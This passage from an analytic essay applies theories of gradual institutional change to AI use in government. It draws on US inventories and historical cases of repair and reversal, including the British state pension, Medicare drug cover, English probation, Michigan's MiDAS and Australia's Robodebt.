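Changes to the same safeguards illustrate two modes. OMB's 2025 memorandum rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's version, which is displacement, although much of the content stayed. Agencies that read the new text narrowly to escape its duties come closer to conversion, as the Supreme Court did when it narrowed the commerce clause. Conversion requires intent, however, so an official who misreads the text out of confusion is not engaged in it.

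Of the 445 high-impact systems, only 16 report an established way to appeal. Another 317 entries leave the question blank, though some of those systems may have an appeals process. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, filled in its missing fields for 90 deployed systems around the April deadline, and the combined file may not include those answers. The figures are therefore better evidence of poor reporting than of missing appeals.

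### Thirty American cases

In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) examines ten cases each from federal, state and municipal government. Dedyaev asks whether each system mainly helps the state control people, for instance by detecting violations or restricting benefits, or mainly supports services.

| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
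| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dedyaev concludes that the federal government uses AI mostly for control and cities use it mostly for service, with the states in between. The federal result is fragile because one of the five control cases is a Postal Service system for sorting parcels, and counting it as support would put support ahead by five to four. Two of the ten cases classed as state AI are laws regulating AI, and another is a camera system run by a city's downtown authority.

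Some of the numbers also look misplaced. Dedyaev's table credits the tax agency's AI with 571 million returns in 2023 and 1,110 million in 2024, and the 2024 figure is more than three returns for every American. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period.

Descriptions of individual systems are more useful, and most of them fit layering. In Seattle, software checks building plans for missing items before a human reviewer sees them. A Patent Office pilot sends applicants a list of similar inventions before the examiner starts work. Fire crews in the city of Lebanon dictate their reports, which has cut writing time by about 75%. In all three cases, officials still make the decisions they made before.

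Two cases look more like displacement. At the border, facial recognition now does the first identity check, and officers mostly step in when it fails or a traveller objects. A November 2025 rule also made biometric data collection mandatory for most non-citizens. In Midland, a chatbot now handles simple requests from residents without dispatchers. But Dedyaev chose cases to show patterns, not to represent all deployments, so they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of deployments fit each mode.

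### Five families of AI

Rocco and Thurston's indicators are a firmer basis for comparison than labels such as "control". Rocco and Thurston did not apply them to AI, so the entries in both tables are inferred from their criteria and from the deployments in each family.

| Family | Are the rules ambiguous? | Effect of existing structures | What a change agent needs | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
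| Office assistants | Yes, about how officials read and draft | They keep the official's duty to decide | A software licence | Same duty, often done from a summary or draft |
| Risk scores | Yes, about whom to check | They protect the official's decision | A contract and control of the queue | Same decision, about different people |
| Reused data systems | Yes, about what the data may serve | They let insiders redirect the system | Authority over access to the data | Same system, new purpose |
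| AI-driven demand from citizens | No, the right to claim or appeal is clear | They make extra staff hard to obtain | Nothing, or enough influence to block an update | Same right, longer wait |
| Agentic services | No, the rules on passports and permits are exact | They usually keep older channels open | Authority to open a channel, and more to close one | New channel beside the old one |

The verdicts follow from the last column more than from the first, because the theorists disagree about ambiguity.

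| Family | Best fit | Runner-up | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | Layering | Drift | Officials spend less time on each file under the same duty to consider it |
| Risk scores | Layering | Conversion | Flagged people lose money before anyone contacts them |
| Reused data systems | Conversion | Layering | The original purpose still determines the budget and design, and new rules govern the second use |
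| AI-driven demand from citizens | Drift | Layering | The office adds a fee, a filter or an AI sorting tool |
| Agentic services | Layering | Displacement | The old channel closes, or no official could decide a case without the agent |

Office assistants are the hardest tools to classify, because many of them may not change any institution. An official who uses Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to tidy an email changes nothing that matters to a claimant. Government Executive counts 102 federal uses that run on Copilot, and officials disagree about how much such tools matter. The Department of Energy classed two Copilot products at a national laboratory as high-impact, then removed the label in April. An agency could test whether an assistant amounts to layering by giving the same fifty files to officials with and without it and comparing their decisions.

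The classification of agentic services is provisional because most have barely started. Announcements are better evidence of what governments hope to do than of how officials will work in two years.

No government inventory would list AI-driven demand, because citizens supply the tools. This family is therefore easy to overlook, although drift is best documented there.

Layering best fits three of the five families and probably most individual systems, but it may account for a much smaller share of the effect on people. The US immigration agency's request for tax records covered more than a million people, while a hundred drafting tools might not change anyone's benefits.

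### Does drift follow layering?

The classification describes deployments at one moment, but an office may pass through several modes. Koreh, Mandelkern and Shpaizman (2019), in *A dynamic theoretical framework of gradual institutional changes*, argue from two cases of Israeli social policy that any single mode produces a real but limited change. That change can weaken an institution's support or internal coherence, giving people who want a larger change another opportunity. The conference version, *A Dynamic Theory of Gradual Institutional Changes*, adds that layering can make untouched parts of an institution easier to convert, and that drift can cause a crisis that makes layering or displacement possible.

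AI use in government may follow a different sequence, in which layering comes first and drift follows. For example, the hypothetical office bought a drafting system and left its reviewers with too little time. This can happen without anyone intending it. Koreh and colleagues write about change agents who seek comprehensive transformation, so their account supports the idea that modes follow one another but not this particular order.

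To confirm the order, a researcher would need to show that the safeguard came before the tool, that its text and official interpretation stayed the same, and that the tool itself changed the conditions in which the safeguard works. Few cases meet all these requirements.

A recent change to record-keeping comes close to drift. Record-keeping rules let an auditor or a court see later how an office reached a decision. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the US National Archives has exempted AI used for "personal convenience" from these rules. If officials do more of their preparation in chatbots under this exemption, the files will record less of it. However, the Archives issued official guidance on how the rules apply, and Galvin and Hacker exclude changes of interpretation from drift.

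Other cases differ. The Dutch student grants department began by adding computers, but the change ended in displacement when Parliament wrote a new act around the software. At Italy's welfare agency, a staff shortage now makes the mail sorter hard to remove, but hiring freezes, not the sorter, caused the shortage. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators edited most of what the tool drafted, which does not suggest that the safeguard was weakening, although the trial was probably too short to reveal any weakening.

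The best-documented cases run in the opposite order, with drift followed by layering, as Koreh and colleagues would expect. Citizens first changed the conditions by flooding offices with AI-written claims, and some governments then introduced AI of their own. The two orders could also form a loop if the government's sorting tool then sends more cases to each reviewer.

Agencies could test the hypothesis with records they already have. Suppose two offices both spend 20 minutes on each review. One installs a drafting tool in 2027 and the other in 2029, and the ministry cuts staff in both in 2028. The tool is the likely cause if review time falls in each office in the year it installs the tool, and the cuts are the likely cause if it falls in both in 2028. A larger test would compare dozens of offices, since two could differ by chance. Some federal agencies would struggle to do this because,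 as Brookings notes, their inventory entries lack the identifiers needed to follow a system from year to year.

At present the argument for layering followed by drift is plausible and the evidence for it is thin.

### When discretion moves, so does the prediction

Mahoney and Thelen predict the mode of change from the strength of vetoes in the political context and the amount of discretion the institution allows. AI can move discretion from caseworkers to system designers, as software did in the Dutch grants department, so the same office can fall into different cells of their grid depending on whose discretion the researcher measures.

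| Whose discretion? | Prediction with strong vetoes | Prediction with weak vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker, low after automation | Layering | Displacement |
| Designer, high after automation | Drift | Conversion |

Suppose 50 officers each decide 80 claims a month, or 4,000 in all, and may depart from a risk score in 5% of them. Each officer can then change the treatment of four claims a month. An engineer who lowers the threshold so that the system flags 12% of claims instead of 8% changes the treatment of 160, the same number that 40 officers could change together. A researcher who interviewed only the officers would find little discretion and expect layering or displacement, and would miss that the engineer could turn the system to a new purpose without asking anyone.

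Veto possibilities also vary within an office. A union can object to a new manual, which its members receive, but not to a threshold it never sees. Vetoes may therefore be weak at the design level even in a country with a strong parliament and strong unions, which makes conversion more likely at that level than the grid suggests for the institution as a whole.

Designers often work outside the agency. Of the fully deployed American uses that give details of how they were built, 72% involved contractors, according to Brookings. A ministry that wants to know why a threshold changed may have to ask a supplier. Dedyaev likewise finds that city systems seldom make final decisions but shift influence to earlier stages, such as model design. Langevin adds that chief AI officers, who grant and track the waivers, also have growing discretion.

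Discretion does not always move this far. Goldsmith and Yang describe SALER, a system that looks for financial irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and may ignore them. In an office like that, front-line staff keep most of their discretion, and the grid points to a single mode of change.

When the answers differ, reporting both is more accurate than averaging them. A risk score can be layering for the caseworker, because it adds one more thing to read, and conversion for the finance director, who can use it to refuse claims at lower cost. The level that can change the most outcomes at once usually affects claimants most.

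### The American cuts of 2025

This analysis assumes that the important changes are gradual, and there is a strong objection to that assumption from the United States. In February 2025 the Trump administration launched the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which promised to use "modern technology" against waste and fraud and then quickly cut the federal workforce. On this view, the decisive event was a political shock of the kind older institutional theory describes, and focusing on modes of gradual change draws attention away from it.

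The objection is largely right about staffing. Agencies that dismiss people within months are not changing gradually, and the administration openly linked AI to the cuts. The government can also stop using a technology quickly. After the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to stop using its software, which Government Executive had found in 25 listed uses.

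However, the cuts did not repeal most of the duties the remaining staff carry out. A law that requires an official to consider each appeal still does so when half the officials have gone. An abrupt cut in staff can therefore start drift, a gradual change in what the law delivers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), which campaigns on digital rights, found agencies adopting AI rapidly but often with fewer resources, and described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

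The cuts may also have slowed AI adoption. Brookings suggests that linking AI to dismissals made staff more hesitant to use it. Many of the AI specialists the previous administration had recruited were still on probation and easy to dismiss. In 2024, federal agencies posted 318 technical vacancies that mentioned AI skills. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings report in April 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise. If AI were simply replacing the people who left, agencies would probably have protected the staff who could run it.

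This objection is strongest in the cases with the poorest records. The federal inventory leaves out AI that DOGE deployed, and Brookings does not report how many jobs each agency lost. A fair test would compare review times and backlogs in agencies that lost many staff and adopted little AI with those in agencies that lost few staff and adopted a lot of AI. Until someone does this, abrupt change explains the decline of any particular American service since 2025 at least as well as gradual change does.

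### Continuity in Whitehall

The opposite objection is that very little has changed. *From Constitutional Neutrality to Mission-Driven Capability* (Kakabadse, 2026) studies 23 British reports and white papers on civil service reform published between 1854 and 2024. Kakabadse coded how each one defined the problem, the remedy it proposed, the theory of government behind it, the tension the remedy created and the obstacles to carrying it out. The same complaints recur for decades, including weak management, fragmented departments and blurred accountability.

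Kakabadse finds that governments added new arrangements but seldom removed old ones, and alternated between giving departments more freedom and pulling authority back to the centre. Recruitment on merit, political neutrality, permanent employment and ministerial responsibility survived these changes. Kakabadse calls this pattern "oscillatory institutional layering" and regards the current programme to "rewire" the state as a further adjustment. On this view, AI could be the latest layer.

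The study's main strength is the long period it covers, because a researcher who looks only at the past three years can easily mistake an ordinary swing for a transformation. But one person did most of the coding, without a second coder to check whether someone else would find the same pattern. Kakabadse also acknowledges that the documents are evidence of what governments intended, not of what they did.

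The selection matters even more for AI because Kakabadse looked at reforms of central government and excluded local government and individual services such as health, where officials decide many individual cases. The principles that survived are also broad enough to outlast large changes in practice. Even if software decided every benefits claim, the minister would still be responsible for benefits, and the few remaining civil servants could still be neutral, permanent and appointed on merit. The top of the state can therefore stay the same while a new kind of office develops below it.

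Kakabadse's cycle predicts that the centre will become more likely to take back control of the rules for AI as arrangements accumulate. In the United States, which lies outside the British sample, OMB set detailed central requirements in 2024 and left much more to the agencies in 2025. If the pattern holds there, a later administration will tighten the rules again, and the number of high-impact systems on the federal list should rise even if agencies buy nothing new.

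## How gradual change was undone in older institutions

A new administration could tighten the American rules on high-impact AI with one memorandum, but that would not bring back retired caseworkers or supply records of decisions that nobody documented. Governments faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to repair pensions, health insurance and probation.

### Why the way back is harder

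The vetoes that let a rule drift also obstruct its repair. If three bodies have to agree before a benefit goes up, any one of them can block the update that would prevent drift, and later the one that would reverse it. Galvin and Hacker add that the people who gain from drift have an advantage. They can quarrel among themselves and still win, because blocking is easy, while a split among the people who lose can defeat a reform. Drift is also slow, so by the time the losers notice it, other schemes may have grown up around the old rule, each with its own defenders.

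Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains why change becomes harder to reverse over time. In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely. Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Drawing a red ball first raises the share of red from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw changes the share by less than one percentage point.

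Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning, coordination with others, and expectations about what others will choose. All four apply to an office that has replaced its manual procedure. It has paid for the new system, its staff have learned to use it, other agencies have connected to it, and everyone plans as if it will stay. Meanwhile, the old skills fade because nobody practises them.

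Some economists think such traps are rare in markets, because an investor who sees a better long-run option can pay to reach it and keep the profit. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution. A badly run agency does not lose its clients to a rival firm, and politicians have short time horizons. If rebuilding a manual service costs £40 million over three years and claimants notice the improvement in the sixth year, a minister who faces an election in the fourth must fund the whole project and gets no credit for it at the polls.

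Repair sometimes becomes possible, and Galvin and Hacker describe one way it can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three parties must all agree on the level of a pension, and their preferred levels are 18%, 22% and 26% of average earnings. At 20% they are stuck, because the first party wants a cut and the others want a rise. If the pension drifts down to 16%, all three prefer 18%, and a reform can pass. But the first party will accept nothing above 20%, which is as far from its ideal as 16% is. A pension that began at 26% would therefore recover less than half of what it had lost. Galvin and Hacker also expect some of the winners to change sides when the losers' responses threaten their influence.

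### The British state pension

A 1973 law first required the British state pension to rise every year (Age UK, 2017), and from 1975 to 1979 it had to rise by the higher of earnings or prices. The Social Security Act 1980 kept only the link to prices, starting with the November 1980 increase, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). Parliament openly replaced the formula, which was displacement. Drift followed, because the new formula stayed in place for three decades while wages grew faster than prices.

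Hansard (1990) and Hansard (1996) record ministers' figures for the pension's value relative to earnings. Later figures come from Euro2day's *Chart that tells a story . . . pensions and earnings*; *Dropping the earnings link for state pensions sets a dangerous precedent*, from the campaigning site Pensions and Savings; and *What a ratchet!* (Curtice and Clegg, 2026), a paper for the Resolution Foundation think tank.

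| Year | Pension | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Basic | Average industrial wage | 27% |
| 1981 | Basic | Average industrial wage | 25% |
| 1990 | Basic | Average earnings | 17.8% |
| 1995 | Basic | Average earnings | 17.5% |
| 2008 | Basic | Average weekly earnings | 15.8% |
| 2010 | Basic | Average earnings | 16.3% |
| 2026 | New | Average earnings | 35% |
| 2026 | New | Median full-time earnings | 30% |

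The table's figures use different measures, so they show the direction of change more reliably than its size. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, estimates that the pension lost around 40% of its value relative to average earnings over the three decades. According to Hansard (1994), a full basic pension was £57.60 a week in April 1994 and would have been £75.10 with the earnings link, a difference of £910 a year for someone on the full pension.

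The Treasury was the main beneficiary, and its gain grew in almost every year. According to Hansard (1997), the old formula would have cost an extra £0.2 billion in 1980–81 and £10.9 billion in 1997–98, both in 1997–98 prices. Restoring the full value in 1997 would therefore have taken about fifty times as much money as in 1981, and the government was already spending that money on other things.

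Pensioners' organisations campaigned throughout. *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock*, by the pensions consultancy LCP, mentions the National Pensioners Convention in particular. They gained most after inflation of 1.1% produced an embarrassing rise of 75p a week in April 2000. The government responded to the outcry by adding £5 the next year, but this one-off rise did not change the formula.

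Governments also worked around the drifting pension by setting up a means-tested minimum income for pensioners, which became Pension Credit in 2003, and tying it to earnings. Curtice and Clegg calculate that this minimum rose from £139 to £208 a week in constant prices between 1997 and 2011, and they credit it with much of the fall in pensioner poverty. But it created a new problem of the kind Galvin and Hacker expect from workarounds. Savings would reduce what people could claim, so as the top-up grew faster than the pension, people on low pay had less and less reason to save.

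That side effect supplied an argument for repair that campaigners had lacked. An independent Pensions Commission, which sat from 2002 to 2006, recommended linking the pension to earnings again, and the Pensions Act 2007 put the link into law, 27 years after the cut it reversed. The coalition government elected in 2010 went further with the "triple lock", a promise to raise the pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Abstract of DWP benefit rate statistics 2025* (2026) lists the basis for each rise since 2011 and shows that the April 2016 rise was the first of these determined by earnings.

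Whether the state pension has regained its old value depends on the measure of earnings. In 2023 the Institute for Fiscal Studies reported that the full new state pension, for people reaching pension age since April 2016, was worth about 30% of median full-time earnings. That is more than the basic pension was worth at any time since at least 1968. Pensions and Savings used average earnings and found both pensions still below the 1979 level after some years of the triple lock. Both findings can be right because high salaries raise the average but hardly affect the median.

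Other losses are permanent. Nobody repaid the missing increases, which add up to about £98 billion for 1980 to 1998, according to figures given to Parliament, before allowing for lower spending on means-tested benefits. Successive governments also abolished the earnings-related part of the state pension, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects younger people to receive less, on average, than they would have if governments had kept it. Many women who retired before 2010 get much less than the full new pension.

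The repair created a new problem, because the triple lock can raise pensions faster than wages over time. Suppose prices rise 10% and wages 6% in one year, and prices rise 2% and wages 6% in the next. Over the two years the pension rises by 16.6% and wages by 12.4%, and the difference is permanent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026) estimates that the triple lock now costs £16 billion a year more than if pensions had been linked only to earnings since 2010. Reversing the policy would mean overcoming opposition from the pensioners who benefit, and the government has promised to keep it until the end of this parliament.

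The law requires only the earnings link. The triple lock is a political commitment beyond it, as the House of Commons Library explains. The government suspended the lock's earnings element for 2022–23, after the pandemic had distorted the wage figures. The restored earnings law also barred ministers from raising the pension in a year when earnings had fallen, so Parliament passed a special act in 2020 to allow a 2.5% rise in April 2021.

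### Indexing Social Security in the United States

The American state pension, Social Security, had no automatic increases at first. Ida May Fuller of Vermont received the first monthly payment, $22.54, in January 1940. Ten years later she was still getting the same amount, although prices had risen by about three-quarters. Congress raised her pension to $41.30 in 1950. For the next two decades, Congress decided when to raise pensions, and often did so shortly before elections.

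In 1972 Congress added an immediate 20% rise in Social Security benefits, along with automatic increases, to a bill on the government's debt limit. Advocates for older people wanted protection from inflation, and some conservatives hoped a formula would cost less than members of Congress competing to raise benefits. Wilbur Mills, chairman of the House tax committee, had resisted indexing because Congress would lose the credit for each rise, but he changed his position while seeking the presidency. The first automatic increase, of 8%, followed in 1975.

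The first formula mistakenly counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired, through their rising wages and again through the percentages applied to those wages. In the simplest case, if wages and prices both rose 8%, a new pension would rise 16.6%. Congress corrected this in 1977. Some people born just after 1916 then received less than slightly older people with similar careers, and they campaigned for years without getting compensation.

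Britain's 1980 link between pensions and prices was also automatic indexing, yet the pension fell relative to wages for thirty years. Since 1977 the American system has adjusted a worker's past earnings for wage growth when it calculates the first pension, and then raised the pension in line with prices. Indexing prevents drift only against the measure used in its formula. In 1983 Congress decided to tax part of the benefits of single people with incomes above $25,000 and did not index that threshold. If it had risen with prices, it would now be about $84,000, so the tax reaches many more pensioners than Congress originally intended.

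### Medicare and the price of medicines

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began in 1965 with good cover for hospitals and doctors and almost none for medicines taken at home. This mattered little until drugs became central to treating heart disease, diabetes and other long-term illnesses. The programme then protected people less, even though the cover it promised had not changed.

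Congress tried to close the gap in Medicare's drug coverage in 1988 but repealed most of the law the next year, after better-off older people protested against the surtax that paid for it. Meanwhile, some former employers paid for medicines, private insurers sold supplementary policies, and Medicaid helped those on the lowest incomes. Any later reform had to fit around these arrangements, as Galvin and Hacker's account of drift would predict.

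The Medicare Modernization Act of December 2003 passed the House by 220 votes to 215, after Republican leaders had held the vote open for almost three hours. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, supported it. The drug benefit started in January 2006, forty-one years after Medicare. Private insurers run the plans, and the act barred the government from interfering in price negotiations between insurers and drug makers. It also paid employers to keep the cover they already offered. Drug makers and insurers had reason to accept this repair to Medicare because it gave them new customers. This is an example of layering, since Congress left the old programme alone and added a private one beside it.

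The first version of Medicare's drug benefit left a gap in coverage. In 2006 a person in the standard plan paid the first $250, a quarter of the next $2,000, and then the full price until total spending reached $5,100. Someone whose medicines cost $5,100 paid $3,600. About six million people moved from Medicaid to the new plans on a single day. Some could not get their medicines in the first weeks, so several states paid for them.

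The private design has cost the government much less than forecasters expected, partly because patents on popular drugs expired. But Congress needed two more laws to finish the repair. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 closed the coverage gap in stages over the next decade. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 capped what a patient pays at $2,000 a year from 2025 and let the government negotiate the prices of some drugs, with the first negotiated prices taking effect in January 2026.

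### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people serving sentences in the community or leaving prison. In June 2014 the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, abolished the 35 local trusts that employed them. A new National Probation Service supervised the people who posed the highest risk, and 21 community rehabilitation companies supervised the rest. Mostly private owners took over these companies in February 2015. A 2007 act already allowed ministers to contract out the work. Peers tried to require both houses to approve the reorganisation, but the Commons removed their amendment.

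This was displacement, but it happened too quickly to be a good example of gradual change. Slower changes followed. The government had wanted to extend supervision to people leaving short prison sentences, who had previously had none, and it hoped that paying companies partly by results would encourage new methods. The courts sent the companies less work than the contracts had assumed, so their income fell and they cut staff. Officers' caseloads grew, and some officers supervised people mainly by telephone.

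The inspectors did most to force the reversal. Dame Glenys Stacey, then chief inspector of probation, called the model "irredeemably flawed" in 2019, shortly after the owner of three of the companies had collapsed. The government had already decided to end the contracts early. Wales took supervision back into public hands in December 2019, and on 26 June 2021 a single public service replaced the arrangement, seven years after the trusts closed.

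Reunification did not restore much of what the trusts had. Each trust had its own local board, whereas the new service is a national organisation run from the ministry. The ministry had rated all 35 trusts good or exceptional in 2012–13. Of the first 31 local units that inspectors rated after reunification, one was good, and the others either required improvement or were inadequate. More than a quarter of probation officer posts were vacant in 2023. Justin Russell, the chief inspector at the time, proposed an independent review of whether to restore local control. Martin Jones, who took over in 2024, has said the service has too few staff, too little experience and too many cases.

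The government recruited about 4,000 trainees in three years, but qualifying takes 15 to 21 months and good judgement about risk takes longer. Suppose a service needs 1,000 officers with five years' experience, has 700, and loses 8% of them a year. If it had hired nobody recently and starts recruiting today, the shortage will grow for five years, until the first recruits have the experience needed. By then, only about 460 of the original 700 will be left.

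Outsourcing is only part of the explanation. The pandemic disrupted supervision just as the two halves of the service were merging, and prison overcrowding led ministers to release people earlier, which gave officers more to do. A comparison with an area that had kept its trusts would help to separate these causes, but no area kept them.

### What a statute can undo

| Case | Original change | Repair | Years to repair | Not restored |
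|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pension | Displacement of the formula, then drift | Earnings link in law, then the triple lock | 27 to the act | Missed increases, earnings-related pensions |
| Social Security | Drift | Automatic indexing | 32 from the first payments | Increases missed in the 1940s |
| Medicare drugs | Drift | Layering of private plans | 38 to the act | Full cover, until later laws |
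| Probation | Displacement | Public takeover | 7 | Local trusts, experienced staff |

Probation had by far the shortest interval between change and reversal, and arguably the least complete recovery. Pension offices could easily pay a higher rate in 2011 because they still had their staff and records and only a number in the formula had to change. Parliament could restructure the probation service on a chosen date, but it could not create officers with ten years' experience by passing a law.

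The mode of change is an imperfect guide to how hard reversal will be. It is more useful to ask whether the loss is in a formula or in staff. The hypothetical benefits office that ran short of reviewers was a case of drift, like the pension. A law could immediately cap the number of cases per reviewer, but it could not supply the missing reviewers.

None of the four cases began as conversion, but the Sherman Act shows how a conversion can be reversed. A statute can do it, though the people who interpret the statute may be the ones who made the conversion possible. Congress tried to exempt unions from the act in 1914, but in 1921 the Supreme Court read the exemption so narrowly that employers could still obtain injunctions against them. Congress largely ended these injunctions with a more precise law in 1932.

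These cases provide the least evidence about undoing layering, the type of gradual change that best fits most AI systems in government, because no one removed a layer in any of them. For example, governments built up Pension Credit while the basic pension was weak, and 1.39 million households in Great Britain still received it in August 2025, long after the basic pension was linked to earnings again.

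### How much four cases can support

This section covers these four institutions because they were all at least partly repaired, so they cannot show how often repair succeeds. Galvin and Hacker chose their cases more carefully, including two that ended in major legislation (health care and welfare) and two that did not (labour law and disability insurance). Four cases are still too few to give a rate, but theirs do show that a drifting rule can stay unrepaired for decades.

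Three of the four cases here also concern older people, who vote in large numbers and have strong organisations. British unemployment benefits make a useful comparison because the same department pays both them and the state pension. The government froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016 and has since raised them with prices. By the Department for Work and Pensions' figures, Jobseeker's Allowance was worth 8.8% less in April 2025 than in 2015, after inflation. The state pension recovered against earnings over roughly the same period.

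The claim about lost capacity is even weaker, because it rests only on probation, where the pandemic and the prison crisis are competing explanations. It is plausible mainly because the mechanism is simple. Experience takes years to acquire, and an organisation that loses experienced staff has fewer people to teach new ones. Governments that have withdrawn automated systems provide a closer test, because some had to find staff to do the work again.

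## How automated state systems have been withdrawn

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have each abandoned an automated or partly automated system for identifying people who had supposedly received too much money from the state. In each case, the government was still refunding and compensating the people it had accused years after the accusations stopped, and the Australian and Dutch governments are still doing so.

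### MiDAS in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. According to the claimants' account, summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent claimants an online questionnaire when the records disagreed. If no answer arrived within ten days, it recorded fraud without any official looking at the case. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking $2,000 too much could owe $10,000 before interest.

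Between 2013 and 2015 the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to Michigan Public (2022). The agency seized money from their bank accounts and part of their wages (Michigan Public, *Two people falsely accused of unemployment fraud can take case to Court*, 2019). The fraud law was meant for people who lie, but it came to cover people who had not answered a message. That is close to conversion, though managers may have thought they were only speeding up the old procedure.

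The automated accusations ended in 2015. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda*, and the legislature amended the law to limit how far a claimant's rights may depend on the system's output, as Dedyaev records. The state also repaid the money it had taken but refused to pay anything more, and a second lawsuit over whether it owed more took nine years.

The claimants in that case argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). In April 2019 the state supreme court held that they had sued in time, but it limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022 it held, by four votes to three, that they could seek money damages (State of Michigan,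 2022; Detroit Free Press, *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash*, 2022). The ruling applies beyond unemployment benefits, so most people can now sue the state for compensation if a state officer violates their rights under the Michigan constitution (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had filed a brief in support of that outcome.

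The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. The settlement received preliminary court approval in January 2023 (Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023)) and final approval in 2024. Divided among all 40,000 people, the money would have been $500 each. The class was smaller, so its members could receive more, but people from whom the agency had begun collecting earlier got no share.

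### Robodebt in Australia

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, describes how the Robodebt scheme worked from July 2015 to November 2019. The welfare department obtained a person's income figure from the tax office, divided it evenly across the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government treated them as owing a debt and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

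Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A student claims it for 13 fortnights without any income, then stops claiming and works for the other 13.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |

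With an income of $1,000 a fortnight, the student would have been entitled to only $100. The department would therefore claim back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although the student owes nothing. Someone who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for the same 13 fortnights would have the same tax record but would owe $5,850. The department could therefore reasonably use a yearly total to start an inquiry, but not to issue a bill.

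Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme started. Beach, quoting the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reports that lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a proposal stating that the change would need legislation. The version prepared for Cabinet in March stated that no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included the scheme.

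Amending the act would have been displacement, and Parliament could have refused. The government instead left the law unchanged and treated a mismatch with tax data, which is useful for choosing whom to investigate, as proof of a debt. This is better described as conversion. Mahoney and Thelen would not expect conversion when a law is worded so exactly. This one lasted more than four years because nobody with the power to stop the scheme enforced the law's wording. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected income averaging many times, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

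The government abandoned the scheme in November 2019, the same month that claimants started a class action. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The first Robodebt settlement, which a judge approved in June 2021, paid about $112 million on top of refunds. Press reports put the total at $1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), the judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up".

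The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class applied to appeal in September 2024, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to settle in 2025, and the attorney-general, Rowland, announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

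On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. The government has also refunded what it collected, and the two settlements together come to as much as $660.5 million, which is most of that amount again.

People who repaid a Robodebt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, and those who did not can take $1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay more but requires evidence. The settlement also covers a new group, people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The court expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by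 the end of July 2028. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. That is fewer than a third of the number the scheme wrongly billed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Automation played a smaller part in the Dutch case. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit from parents over minor errors, such as a missing signature, and treated many of them as fraudsters. A risk model helped choose whom to check, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But officials made the demands, and the highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Switching off the model would have changed who received demands but would not have made them fairer.

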